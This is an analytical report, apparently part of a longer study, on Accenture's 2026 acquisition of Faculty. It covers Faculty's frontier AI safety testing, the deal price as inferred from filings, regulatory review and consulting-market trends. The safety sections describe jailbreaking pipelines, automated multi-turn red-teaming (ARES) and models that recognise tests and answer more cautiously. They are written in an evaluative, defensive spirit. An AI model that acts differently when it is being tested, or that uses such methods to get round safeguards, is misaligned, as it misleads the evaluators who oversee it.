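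Accenture's *Fact Sheet* says the company delivers its expertise through services, platforms "and increasingly, software". Frontier supports that ambition only if Faculty can reuse most of what it builds. The connectors and ready-made templates in Faculty's *Decision Engineer Tooling and Workflows* should help, and so should its focus on clinical trials, where drug companies follow similar steps. Knowing how much less work the second drug company needs than the first would settle the matter, but Faculty has not published that figure.

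AI may reduce custom work. Hardwick writes that an expert can now describe a process and have coding agents produce the simulation "in minutes", a job that used to take serious software engineering. The Developer Studio applies the same idea to finding and fixing errors. If he is right, Faculty can set up Frontier for each client with fewer people. But clients can use the same agents, so a drug company with good data and its own statisticians would then find it easier to do what Gilead did.

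## Testing AI models for safety before the sale

The January 2026 announcement of the sale credited Faculty with safety work for OpenAI and Anthropic, and with baseline safety assessments with the AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic has described a set of tests that Faculty helped to build and published its models' scores on them. The British government has published contracts, with prices and dates but no findings. OpenAI's chief executive has praised Faculty's work, but neither OpenAI nor Faculty seems to have published any details of it.

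### Two meanings of "AI safety"

Faculty and Accenture use the term "AI safety" for two jobs that have little in common: testing other companies' frontier models, and making a client's own system fair, private and explainable.

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads chest scans. The tool is right for 95% of 800 patients from one ethnic group but only 70% of 200 from another. Its overall accuracy is 90%, a figure that doesn't show the unfairness to the second group. Privacy means nobody can use the tool to recover a patient's records. Explainability means a doctor can find out what led to a result, much as NHS managers could see which data had raised a hospital forecast. The builder can usually fix such faults before the hospital starts using the tool.

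Frontier testing examines what harm a stranger could do with a model that the tester didn't build and can't fix. The people at risk may never have used the model. Making AI safe for clients is a different job, and a company can be good at either job without any experience of the other. The promise of "safe and secure" AI for Accenture's clients is therefore not evidence of skill in frontier testing.

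### Contracts with the British government

In June 2023 the British technology ministry employed only one full-time researcher on frontier AI. The government had just created the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI later that year, and it needed outside help. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that "a neutral third party" had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be assessing their own models. By the end of October the taskforce had listed 11 partner organisations in its second report, including RAND, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Faculty, which built no large models of its own.

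Public notices show three contracts, worth £1.84 million in total.

| Dates | Value | Work | How Faculty won it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September to 3 November 2023 | £487,325 | Safety research linked to the AI Safety Summit | Direct award |
| 11 January to 11 April 2024 | £1,054,475 | Research on four kinds of risk | Direct award |
| 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 | £298,630 | Mapping the defences of AI systems | Small competition or direct purchase from a supplier list |

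The government justified the first award, in Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services*, by stating that only Faculty could supply the work "owing to technical reasons". It described the work as a link to a "unique capability" but did not name the capability, so outsiders cannot judge the claim. A second notice of the same contract, in Contracts Finder (2023), links to the summit, which Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November. The Taskforce was preparing ten-minute demonstrations of AI risks for the first day, and Faculty probably worked on some of them. A government announcement, reproduced in North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), is more specific about the subject, stating that Faculty and two other firms, Advai and Gryphon Scientific, were to study how AI systems can improve people's abilities in specialised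 fields.

For the second contract, Contracts Finder (2024) lists "Multi modal models, Jailbreaking pipeline, Bio data obfuscation and Spear-phishing". Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its limits, and a jailbreaking pipeline would try many such attacks automatically. Spear-phishing is fraud using messages written for one victim, which a language model could make much cheaper. "Bio data obfuscation" is unclear, but it could mean keeping hazardous biological data from a model, or disguising a request so that a filter misses it.

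According to Contracts Finder (2024), the institute wanted a partner for the third contract to map how attackers might get past the defences of selected closed-source systems, whose inner workings the developer keeps private. The partner had to list the places where an outsider can feed input into a system, the methods of attack and the safeguards against them. This work was narrower than the study of criminal and other harmful uses of language models that the Guardian described. The institute's order form lists two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa, but the details of the work are in a separate specification.

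These notices confirm that the institute hired Faculty repeatedly, but none of them names a model or gives a result that would confirm the "baseline safety assessments". The technology ministry refused to discuss individual contracts when The Guardian (2025) asked about Faculty's work. The contracts were also small relative to Faculty's revenue, with the first two equal to about 5% of revenue for the year to March 2024 and the third to less than 1% of the following year's.

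### How an evaluation runs

An evaluator first has to decide who might misuse a model and what harm they could do. For biological weapons, Anthropic uses two capability thresholds. The lower one concerns people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, and the higher one concerns government weapons programmes with moderate resources. A model that explains textbook methods could help a beginner a great deal but be useless to a government laboratory, so each threshold needs its own tests.

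The evaluator then writes tasks that need some of the same skills as making a real weapon, since nobody can ask a model or a volunteer to make one. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote questions for Anthropic about engineering harmless organisms. Such questions are safer to use, but it is hard to decide which score should cause alarm.

Human scores, called baselines, help with that decision. On a SecureBio virology test, for example, experts averaged 22.1% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 47.7%. Without the experts' result, 47.7% would look like a poor mark. The AI Security Institute compares models' performance on cyberattack tasks with levels of work experience. It found that models could complete apprentice-level tasks (less than a year of experience) in 2023 and some expert-level tasks (typically more than ten years) in 2025.

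The next step is elicitation, or trying to draw out everything the model can do. Anthropic gives the model specialised tools and time to reason, and rewrites the instructions after studying its failures. It also tests "helpful-only" versions, from which it has removed the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses may still have the dangerous knowledge, and an attacker may later find a way round the safeguard. For its automated biology tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported the highest score that any version achieved.

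Grading is easy if a computer can check the answer, but a written plan needs an expert with a marking scheme, and experts disagree. After human graders marked answers to 33 questions on biological weapons, Anthropic judged the results to have low reliability.

The most direct test is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others with only the internet. Uplift is the first group's average score divided by the second's. In a trial for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan a dangerous biology project. Deloitte, a competitor of Accenture, graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the group with the model averaged 63%, an uplift of about 2.5. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 was acceptable and that five or more would add significant risk.

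Anthropic gives both averages as plus or minus 13 points. If this is the spread among participants and each group had nine people, a standard calculation puts the true uplift between about 1.8 and 3.6. The measured figure was below 2.8, but the true one could easily have been above 2.8. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the lower of its two thresholds for this model. A larger trial would narrow the range, but halving it would take about four times as many people. Automated tests are much cheaper to repeat, and the AI Security Institute has since released a tool that keeps running them where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

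### The biology tasks for Anthropic

Faculty's best-documented safety work is a set of six automated computational biology tasks, which Anthropic used to test whether its models were approaching the higher threshold. The tasks involve several steps of analysis and design related to pathogens. The model works in an isolated computer environment with the kind of software biologists use to compare genetic sequences, find mutations and predict their effects, or predict protein shapes. It has to search large databases and correct its own mistakes. Most answers earn partial credit, so a model can take an unexpected route and still score.

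Outside partners helped set a lower and an upper bound for each task. Anthropic explained in September 2025 that it treated an average score below the lower bound as evidence that a model had not reached the higher threshold. A score above the lower bound meant that the task could no longer provide this evidence, but it did not show that the model was dangerous. Faculty's specialists and Anthropic's staff also read many of the models' attempts.

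| Models | System card | Tasks on which Anthropic reported scores below the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 4 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 3 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3 of 6 |

A system card is the report that a developer issues with a model. In the first one, Anthropic judged that the two models were still "substantially far away" from speeding up this kind of work, although half of their attempts at one task had passed the lower bound. Four months later, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* described that model as "trending towards the ability to help" but still well below the thresholds. That is hard to reconcile with the results, because the model was clearly below the bar on only half the tasks. Perhaps Anthropic meant the upper bounds, which the average scores on two of the other three tasks did not reach.

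The November card contains a similar contradiction. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 continued to perform below the rule-out threshold on these tasks, but in the detailed results it reported that the model had crossed the lower bound on three of the six, as earlier models had. The decision not to apply stricter safeguards may still have been right, because it also rested on other evidence, including an uplift trial with doctoral-level experts. But that trial measured an uplift of 1.97, and Anthropic had said in advance that anything above 2 would be an important warning sign.

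High scores on the tasks were also hard to interpret, because a model could sometimes do very well by finding the answer in published research or remembering it from training, without doing the analysis. Anthropic calls this data leakage and reported it in both May and September. Since leakage can only raise a score, the low scores are more trustworthy than the high ones. But a developer could also attribute any worrying result to leakage, and only new tasks with unpublished answers could show whether that was correct. Anthropic did not report how many times it ran each task or how well human biologists did on them.

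Faculty helped to write these tests and interpret the attempts, while Anthropic ran the tests and decided what to publish. Faculty was therefore a supplier to Anthropic's own testing programme rather than an independent examiner of its models. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science built other biology tests for the same system cards.

### Searching by hand and by machine

Faculty also does red teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous answers out of a model. In *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026), Faculty's head of AI safety and security explains that testing a model with a single dangerous question can underestimate what it will reveal. A patient user may begin with innocent questions and get more from the tenth answer than from a direct request. Experts are good at steering such conversations, but they may have as little as ten hours for a whole subject. Two experts who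 start from the same question also soon go in different directions, which makes models hard to compare.

Faculty and SecureBio built a system called ARES to search more widely. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, provided money for the work. One part of ARES writes opening questions and another plays the attacker over several exchanges. A third scores each conversation on qualities such as accuracy, detail and willingness to help. ARES then uses the highest-scoring conversations to write the next questions, and an expert can take over any conversation that looks promising.

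Seven SecureBio biologists tested two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, in one session with ARES and another with an ordinary chat window. In the chat window, they held a median of five conversations per session, some up to 50 messages long. With ARES, they generated hundreds across their sessions. Risk scores generally rose, but not all the increases were statistically significant. The models' willingness to help with hazardous requests rose most clearly. Clarke published the results in June 2026, after the sale, and did not say when the experiment took place.

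A test with few conversations can easily miss a rare failure. If a model gives a dangerous answer in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* independent conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, a tester has about a 5% chance of seeing a dangerous answer in five conversations and about an 87% chance in 200. Five harmless conversations are therefore very weak evidence of safety. Even a model that failed 45% of the time would pass all five about once in 20 attempts.

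This calculation makes ARES look somewhat better than it is, since its conversations build on one another and five conversations by an expert are probably better than five by a machine. The experts still preferred to work by hand when a line of questioning needed creativity or fine judgement, and they had mixed confidence in the automatic scores. Clarke also accepts that the set-up may have raised some scores. It is still unknown whether the method works on models with stronger safeguards, such as those made by Faculty's best-known clients.

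More conversations do not help if the model realises it is being tested. Clarke notes that models sometimes recognise test-like questions and answer more cautiously. The problem has grown since the tests of 2025. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. A cautious answer from such a model may not show how it behaves with ordinary users. Long, natural conversations make the test harder to recognise, which is a good argument for Faculty's approach, but no one can be sure that the model has not recognised it.

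### OpenAI and control over the results

The main public evidence of Faculty's work for OpenAI is a testimonial on Faculty's website from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman calls Faculty "a natural and wonderful partner" and thanks it for contributing to red teaming. The Stack (2026) mentioned the testimonial in its report on the sale announcement, so the work took place before Accenture owned Faculty. Altman does not name a model, give a date or describe any findings.

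OpenAI did not mention Faculty when it described its outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of safety questionnaires that AI companies filled in. It named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the British and American government institutes. This does not contradict Altman, because OpenAI gave the three firms only as examples. But the subject, scale and results of Faculty's work remain unknown, so there is no way to tell whether Faculty found a problem that OpenAI then fixed.

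OpenAI told the survey that it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to the developer. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), for example, mentions that the British and American institutes tested o1 before its release but does not include the results. The institutes published their own account later that month. A government body can publish its findings more easily than a hired firm, which normally needs its client's permission.

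The developer also controls which version outsiders see. OpenAI gave its external red teamers a nearly finished version of o1, then released a slightly later one. It judged that the earlier results still applied because the later changes had mostly improved how the model followed instructions and formatted its answers. That judgement is reasonable if the changes were as small as OpenAI described, but testers without the final version could not check it.

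## January to March 2026: the agreement, the price and the approvals

Accenture agreed on 6 January 2026 to buy Faculty from its founders, several investment funds and what Apax called a "long list of angel investors". The funds included Apax's digital fund, LocalGlobe, Mercuri, RockSpring and Metaplanet, the investment firm of the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. LocalGlobe had waited ten years for a return. Saul Klein said it invested in January 2016, when Faculty had about ten people.

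### The agreement

Goldman Sachs was Faculty's financial adviser. Simpson Thacher's notice *Accenture to Acquire Faculty* (2026) lists Faculty and its shareholders as the law firm's clients. Faculty's managers had their own lawyers, Slaughter and May. Managers often have separate lawyers when a buyer wants them to stay, because their interests then differ from the investors'. A departing fund wants as much as possible for its shares, while the buyer may prefer to hold some money back for staff who stay for two or three years. Warner had an interest on both sides, as a founder selling his company and as the buyer's next chief technology officer.

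The companies did not disclose the price, how much of it Accenture would pay in cash, whether any of it depended on Faculty's later results, or what Warner and his staff would get for staying. Accenture still gave no terms when it completed the purchase in March. It probably had no duty to, because American rules require a listed company to give details of acquisitions material to its business, and $1 billion was only about 1.5% of Accenture's total assets.

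### Where the $1 billion came from

The figure came from two of the sellers, Apax Digital and Mercuri. They said the deal had made Faculty a unicorn, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Accenture swoops for UK start-up Faculty amid AI services pivot* (2026), on the trade site Consultancy.uk. BusinessCloud also attributes the statement to them. Mark Beith of Apax listed "becoming a unicorn" among Faculty's achievements in his firm's announcement. Alan Hudson, a partner at Mercuri, called Faculty "the first UK tech unicorn of 2026" on LinkedIn, as TechRound (2026) reported.

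Neither quotation gives a price. "Unicorn" implies only a minimum of $1 billion, which the press turned into a figure for the deal. BusinessCloud reported that the deal was worth "more than $1 billion", and *Accenture to buy UK AI firm Faculty in USD $1bn deal* (Salivio, 2026) valued it at $1 billion. The many reports therefore do not independently confirm the price. Investment funds like to announce a unicorn because a successful sale helps them raise their next fund, but these two funds also knew what Accenture was paying them.

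Their wording suggests that the sale, rather than an earlier investment, first valued Faculty at over $1 billion. If so, Faculty was a unicorn for the 69 days before it became a subsidiary. Its last reported valuation before the sale was £80 million, in 2019.

The sterling figures of £740 million and £746 million are both conversions of $1 billion, at about $1.35 and $1.34 to the pound. A third figure, "over £600 million", is different, since £600 million is only about $810 million at the same exchange rates.

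### What Accenture's filings show

Accenture's shares trade in New York, so it files quarterly accounts, called Form 10-Q, with the American markets regulator. Many figures in these accounts are running totals from the start of the financial year in September, and subtracting the previous total gives the figure for a single quarter. Accenture's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the period to 28 February covers the business up to 16 days before the company completed its purchase of Faculty. The purchase is included in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the period to 31 May.

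| $ million | Six months to February | Nine months to May | March to May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisitions, net of cash acquired | 1,856.7 | 2,815.4 | 959 |
| Goodwill added: Europe, Middle East and Africa | 30.8 | 876.1 | 845 |
| Goodwill added: Americas | 1,347.6 | 1,349.7 | 2 |
| Goodwill added: Asia Pacific | 587.5 | 599.9 | 12 |
| Cash spent on businesses and investments | 1,967.8 | 3,004.0 | 1,036 |

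The companies Accenture bought between March and May, including Faculty, therefore cost about $959 million in total, net of the cash they held. Faculty's recorded price was no higher than this, unless Accenture also reduced the recorded cost of earlier acquisitions during the quarter.

Accenture does not break the $959 million down by company. In Accenture's *Second Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026), Julie Sweet names eight companies besides Faculty that Accenture had already bought that fiscal year. She also lists Faculty among the first half's investments, although it closed after the half had ended. By the end of May, Accenture had made 13 acquisitions that year, according to its *Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026), so up to four others could have closed in the same quarter as Faculty. One may be Cabel,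 which Accenture had announced but not completed by 19 March. Ookla, which has much more revenue than Faculty, was also pending then, but it probably closed in the summer, since Accenture added almost no goodwill in the Americas in the spring.

Goodwill is the amount by which a purchase price exceeds the value of the identifiable assets bought, minus the debts taken on. Accenture added $860 million of goodwill in the quarter, $845 million of it in the region that includes Britain. In the previous six months it had added only $31 million there, despite buying Decho in Britain and Orlade in France. If the other spring purchases were about as small, Faculty accounts for nearly all of the $845 million, and its booked price was probably around $900 million.

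The year-end figures are consistent with this. AlphaSense records $4.9 billion spent on 17 acquisitions over the full year, including $1.9 billion in the last quarter. That leaves $3 billion for the first nine months, the figure Accenture gave in June. The October summary has no separate price for Faculty.

### How both figures can be right

A booked price of $900 million is compatible with a headline figure of $1 billion. The filings leave out the cash that came with the company, but Faculty had only £12 million (about $16 million) in March 2025.

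Payments to staff could explain more of the difference. Under American accounting rules, a payment that an employee would lose by leaving counts as wages for future work, not as part of the purchase price, even if the buyer promised it in the same negotiation. Suppose Accenture paid $910 million for the shares, after deducting $20 million of cash that came with the company, and promised $70 million to people who stayed. The whole package would total $1 billion, but the filings would show $910 million, leaving $49 million for the quarter's other purchases. Shared among 400 people, $70 million is $175,000 each, although founders and senior engineers would normally get most of it.

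Later payments tied to Faculty's results are a less likely explanation. Accenture would have to include their estimated value in the price immediately, before paying the cash, but it seems to have paid almost the whole price by the end of May. It spent $1,036 million in the quarter on businesses and investments. About $73 million of that probably went on minority stakes in other companies, because the value of those stakes in its accounts rose by that amount. The remaining $963 million is very close to the $959 million recorded for acquisitions.

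A figure well above $1 billion is harder to reconcile with the accounts. If the total were $1.1 billion, staff awards would have to be at least about $125 million, or more than $300,000 per employee, even if Accenture had bought nothing else that quarter. The "over £600 million" figure fits better, because $900 million is about £666 million.

### Eighteen times revenue

Faculty's revenue was £41.7 million in the year to March 2025, so a price of £740 million was about 18 times revenue. The filings suggest a slightly lower multiple.

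| Assumed price | In pounds | Multiple of revenue, year to March 2025 | Multiple if revenue then grew by another 29% | Price per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (headline) | £740 million | 17.7 | 13.8 | $2.5 million |
| $959 million (ceiling from filings) | £710 million | 17.0 | 13.2 | $2.4 million |
| $900 million (estimate) | £666 million | 16.0 | 12.4 | $2.25 million |

The fourth column assumes that Faculty kept growing at the same rate. It is probably the fairest, because the 2025 accounts were almost a year old when the sale closed.

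On any of these figures, Accenture paid far more per dollar of Faculty's revenue than investors were paying per dollar of Accenture's. In the three months to February, Accenture bought back its shares at an average of $246.09. That price valued the company at about $153 billion, or roughly twice its annual revenue and $195,000 per employee. To be worth $1 billion at twice revenue, Faculty would need annual sales of $500 million, nearly nine times what it had. At 29% annual growth, Faculty would take more than eight years to reach that level. Accenture's valuation has since fallen. In the summer it bought back shares at an average of $131.89, which valued the company at little more than one year's revenue.

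The price makes more sense if Accenture expected Faculty to improve the rest of its business. A 1% rise in Accenture's revenue would add about $740 million a year, or about $117 million in operating profit at its usual margin of just under 16%. That alone would repay $1 billion in eight or nine years. Warner's appointment is consistent with this plan. But nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, could reliably separate that 1% from the growth Accenture would have had anyway.

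Investors noticed that Accenture was spending more on acquisitions. On the March call, Jonathan Lee, an analyst at Guggenheim Partners, asked whether it was buying larger or younger companies, paying higher multiples or looking for intellectual property. Sweet replied that Accenture increasingly saw a chance to build or buy products where the market had none, and gave Faculty's "really unique decision intelligence product" as an example. VectorShift notes in a summary of the call that Accenture had paid higher multiples for some recent acquisitions, which would add less to its profit margin at first. VectorShift does not name them, but Faculty is an obvious candidate.

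Sweet's emphasis on the product fits poorly with the accounts. At the end of May, Accenture valued all the technology it had acquired with other companies at $127 million after amortization, only $20 million more than in February. The value recorded for Frontier as technology can therefore be only a small part of Faculty's price. Accenture recorded most of the price as goodwill, which under American accounting rules includes the value of a skilled workforce. Goodwill also includes what a buyer hopes to earn from products that do not exist yet. The accounts therefore suggest that Accenture paid mainly for people and expectations, and much less for the software Faculty had already written.

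The sellers did well in any case. The headline price was more than nine times Faculty's reported 2019 valuation, before adjusting for shares issued later, and about 18 times the total money the company had raised.

### Who had to approve the sale

Apax wrote that completion depended on "required regulatory approvals" and Simpson Thacher wrote that it depended on "required regulatory approval", but neither named a regulator. The law firm's team included two competition lawyers, though such lawyers often also handle national security filings.

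The approval most likely to be required was the British government's, under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Anyone who wants to buy more than 25% of a company that does certain work in one of 17 sensitive fields must notify the government first. A purchase completed without clearance is legally void. The fields include defence and artificial intelligence, and the legal definition of AI covers systems that identify or track people and objects. Faculty had defence contracts, and its partner Hadean had described their joint work on identifying and tracking subjects from drones.

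Judging by the timing, officials probably cleared the sale at the first of two possible stages of review. They have 30 working days to review a notification once they have accepted it, and can then open a full assessment lasting another 30 working days, with extensions. Accenture completed the purchase 49 working days after signing, which was long enough for the first stage but not for both at full length, unless the companies had notified the government before they signed. The government publishes orders that block a purchase or attach conditions to it, but not routine clearances. Accenture's March announcement mentions no conditions.

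The Competition and Markets Authority, which reviews mergers in Britain, was a smaller obstacle. Companies do not have to notify it of a merger. It can normally investigate only if the target has British sales of more than £100 million, or if the two companies together supply at least a quarter of some market. Faculty's revenue was less than half that threshold, and many firms sell AI consulting.

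The competition review is about harm to customers, and the security review cannot block a sale for the sake of industrial policy. Neither is designed to decide whether Britain is better off keeping a company like Faculty, and neither regulator has a general duty to consider whether a company that tests AI models should belong to one that sells services involving those models.

### The claim to be the largest

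TechRound called the sale the largest acquisition of a privately held British AI company to date, and Salivio reported that it "is described as" the largest, without saying by whom. Neither lists earlier sales.

The word "privately" matters because the American investment firm Thoma Bravo paid about $5.3 billion in 2024 for Darktrace, a Cambridge AI cybersecurity company then listed on the London Stock Exchange. Among sales of private companies, Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind is much better known than Faculty's sale, but its reported price was only about £400 million. Visa paid a price closer to Faculty's, about £700 million according to press reports, when it bought Featurespace, a Cambridge company whose AI detects payment fraud, in December 2024.

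Faculty's sale was certainly one of the largest of its kind, but it is unclear whether it was the largest because Accenture has not published the price. The sale ranks above Featurespace's at the headline price of £740 million, but below it at the £666 million that the filings suggest. The two estimates are too close and too uncertain to settle the question.

### Selling British AI companies abroad

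Supporters of the sale saw it as a success for Britain. Beith said it "showcases the strength of the UK's AI ecosystem" and gave Faculty a global platform. City AM's *Accenture bets on British AI talent with Faculty buy* reported that the deal "cements the City's role as a global talent hub". Critics of such sales could agree and still object that a talent hub may train people for companies owned and based elsewhere. In 2025 a House of Lords committee warned that Britain risked becoming an incubator for technology firms that then scale up abroad.

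The best economic argument for selling is that the money can pay for new companies. TechRound reports that more than 400 student start-ups launched at University College London over five years raised more than £355 million in total. Faculty's headline price was about twice that. If LocalGlobe and the angel investors put much of their share into other young British firms, the country could gain more than it lost. But nobody has published how the proceeds were divided, and a large fund like Apax's can invest its share anywhere in the world.

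Faculty's alternatives to a sale also had drawbacks. The company was losing money, and its investors would eventually want a return. It could have raised more capital or tried to list its shares, but it would have struggled to persuade stock market investors to pay 18 times revenue for a business that earned most of its income from the work of skilled staff. Staying independent would also have been risky. Consultancy.uk found that only a third of Europe's leading unicorns of 2015 were profitable a decade later.

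Critics have a stronger argument about who benefits from public money. Contracts with the Home Office, the NHS and the education department gave Faculty difficult problems and helped it build the reputation it sold. The government received the systems it had paid for, but it owned no shares and so had no part of the gain. The same is true of almost every government supplier, and Faculty's private clients also helped build its reputation. The argument would support the state taking small stakes in young companies that depend heavily on its contracts, but not blocking their sale later.

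Control is harder to replace. An independent Faculty could decide in London to turn down a profitable customer or keep a team on British public work. After March 2026, Accenture could make such decisions, and it has other clients whose interests may conflict with those of a British ministry. DeepMind has shown that a company can keep its laboratory in London and go on hiring there under a foreign owner, while the parent gains the final say over its work. Faculty has less technology than DeepMind that a rival could not reproduce, so Britain loses less if the owner changes its plans. Faculty's engineers can also resign and start another company nearby. The departments that rely on its systems are less free to leave, and their contract terms matter more to them than the owner's nationality.

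## Consultancies buying AI firms, 2023 to 2026

Accenture's shares fell by as much as 20% on 18 June 2026, three months after it completed its purchase of Faculty. It was the worst day in the shares' history. Dina (2026), in *Accenture stock drops 20%, buys $4.18bn of cybersecurity*, attributed the fall to investors' growing fear that AI will severely weaken the consulting business.

There were also more ordinary reasons, including a 3% fall in new bookings at constant exchange rates. On the day's results call, Accenture blamed the conflict in the Middle East for about $100 million of lost revenue, and said that a couple of large managed-services contracts had slipped into the next financial year. Jain and Khandelwal (2026), in *Accenture postQ*, still called the results broadly in line with expectations. In July, O'Toole (2026), in *Accenture, AI and the danger of believing the headlines*,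 argued that hype about AI misrepresents the company's business. On 1 October the shares rose 15.8% to $212.30, according to Insider Monkey's *Accenture (ACN) Soars 15.8% as Q4 Earnings, AI Bookings Crush Disruption Fears*. Accenture's business can't have changed that much in 15 weeks, so the share price is poor evidence of how AI is affecting it.

### Fewer hours for the same work

The fear is reasonable, because a consultancy that charges by the hour loses revenue when AI shortens a job. If AI cuts the hours in each project by 30% and the hourly rate stays the same, the firm needs about 43% more projects to earn the same revenue (1/(1 − 0.30) ≈ 1.43). Fixed prices delay the loss only until clients renegotiate.

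Clients can also do more of the work themselves. A company that once needed 20 outside programmers to connect two systems may now manage with three of its own and a coding agent. In-house work can also include the kind Faculty does. Gilead, for example, built its own model for forecasting clinical trials.

AI has had little effect on Accenture's staffing so far. The company's workforce grew by about 4.5% in the year to August 2026, to 814,000, while its revenue grew by about 5% at constant exchange rates. If AI were already replacing much of the labour, revenue would have grown much faster than the workforce. The gap between the two growth rates may widen soon, since Accenture expects to hire fewer people next year than this year, according to AlphaSense.

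Accenture wants income that does not depend on headcount, which it calls "non-FTE revenue". FTE stands for full-time equivalent, the unit consultancies use to count staff. On the March 2026 call, Julie Sweet told investors that Faculty would give Accenture a platform for earning this revenue in areas of AI where clients' needs were not yet met.

### The laboratories move into services

Accenture's AI suppliers have also started to compete with it. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a new services company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to install Claude models in mid-sized businesses. The same month OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with more than $4 billion from outside investors. It also agreed to buy Tomoro, a British AI consultancy with about 150 specialists, in a deal similar to Accenture's purchase of Faculty but smaller.

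Both ventures rely on forward-deployed engineers, a role Palantir made famous, who work inside a client's offices and build systems around its data and habits. AI laboratories have an advantage in this work because their engineers know what the next model will do and can pass a client's complaints straight to the people training it. But those engineers have an obvious reason to recommend their employer's model, whereas a consultancy can in principle choose among several.

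The competition is closest for mid-sized customers. In June, a month after the laboratories' announcements, Accenture said it was about to launch Accenture Edge, a business for companies with revenue of $300 million to $3 billion, a market it put at $240 billion a year. Anthropic's venture targets largely the same customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic still need help with the largest clients, because neither has enough people to reorganise a bank or a health service. S&P Global (2025) noted Accenture's recent alliances with both, and by October Accenture was calling itself the leading partner of the top three developers of frontier models. Those partnerships are worth a lot to Accenture now, but they would be worth less if the laboratories learned from them how to do the work alone, or if models became easy enough to install without help. According to AlphaSense's summary of the October call,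 clients can increasingly reach frontier models through business software they already use.

### The $3 billion programme

Accenture's main response to generative AI began in June 2023, when it promised to invest $3 billion over three years in its data and AI business. It planned to double its data and AI staff from 40,000 to 80,000 through hiring, training and acquisitions. By March 2026 it had more than 85,000.

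Faculty's 400 people are less than 0.5% of the 85,000 total, so the purchase added almost nothing towards the headcount target. The total also covers a wide range of skills, and may include both someone who moves a retailer's sales records to a new database and a physicist who builds hospital forecasts. Accenture does not publish how many of the 85,000 could do Faculty's work.

eWeek called the Faculty deal the "culmination" of the programme. It came near the end of the three years, and at about $1 billion it would account for a third of the budget. But Accenture has never published a list of what the $3 billion bought, and it may not have counted Faculty at all.

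The programme's earlier acquisitions were much smaller. In 2025 Accenture bought Halfspace, a Danish AI developer, and agreed to buy NeuraFlash, an American consultancy that sets up AI agents and Salesforce's customer-management software. The Stack described NeuraFlash as a generative AI consultant, while Sweet listed it in March 2026 under expansion into the mid-market, beside a reseller of business software. Both descriptions fit, which is a reason to be wary of any count of Accenture's "AI acquisitions".

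Accenture then began to buy fewer and larger companies.

| Year to August | Acquisitions | Total spent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 46 | $6.6 billion | $143 million |
| 2025 | 23 | $1.5 billion | $65 million |
| 2026 | 17 | $4.9 billion | $288 million |

In December 2025 Accenture expected to spend $3 billion on acquisitions in 2026. It had raised that figure to $5 billion by March and $9 billion by June, though some of the spending was delayed until September.

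### The $923 million restructuring

While Accenture was buying specialists, it was also laying off other staff. In September 2025 it announced a six-month programme, costing up to $865 million, that included laying off people it could not retrain (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Accenture’s $865 million reinvention includes saying goodbye to people*). The final cost was $923 million, including $628 million in severance, according to The Motley Fool's *Accenture (ACN) Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

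Accenture's workforce fell from 791,000 to 779,000 in the three months to August 2025, then grew by 35,000 over the next year. The company was replacing people more than it was shrinking. Sweet said in March that Accenture would hire more entry-level staff than the year before, which she called important for its "financial model". Consultancies make much of their profit by selling junior staff's time for well above its cost. They would lose that margin if AI did the junior work and clients refused to pay a similar price for it.

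Accenture requires the employees who stay to use the new tools, and has made AI use a formal part of performance reviews. By March, 192,000 employees had completed a course on AI agents. Completing a course is weak evidence that someone can build a reliable system, but it may be enough for the many consultants who only need to know what to ask a specialist for.

### The end of separate AI figures

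For two and a half years, Accenture published sales figures for what it calls advanced AI. This covers generative AI, AI agents and physical AI such as robotics. It leaves out data work, older machine learning and software that automates routine office tasks. This definition would have excluded the hospital forecasting system that Faculty became known for.

Accenture's new bookings for advanced AI rose from $300 million in the fiscal year to August 2023 to about $3 billion in fiscal 2024 and $5.9 billion in fiscal 2025. For September to November 2025, it reported another $2.2 billion, or 10.5% of its total bookings of $20.9 billion. Revenue from advanced AI in the same quarter was about $1.1 billion, or 5.9% of its total revenue of $18.7 billion.

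Some press reports mixed up Accenture's AI bookings and AI revenue. The Stack, for example, gave AI's share as "10.5% of its Q1 2026 bookings, or $1.1 billion", but the $1.1 billion was revenue.

Over the whole period, Accenture booked about $11.5 billion of advanced AI work and had earned $4.8 billion of it by November 2025. Much of the rest was probably work still to do, but that income is not guaranteed, because clients can end most of Accenture's contracts at short notice with little or no penalty, according to its quarterly accounts.

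Accenture's average AI project also stayed small. The first figures, in 2023, covered about 100 projects worth $100 million, or $1 million each. The final ones covered 11,000 projects worth $11.5 billion, still only about $1 million each. There may be a few very large contracts among thousands of trials, which the average would not show.

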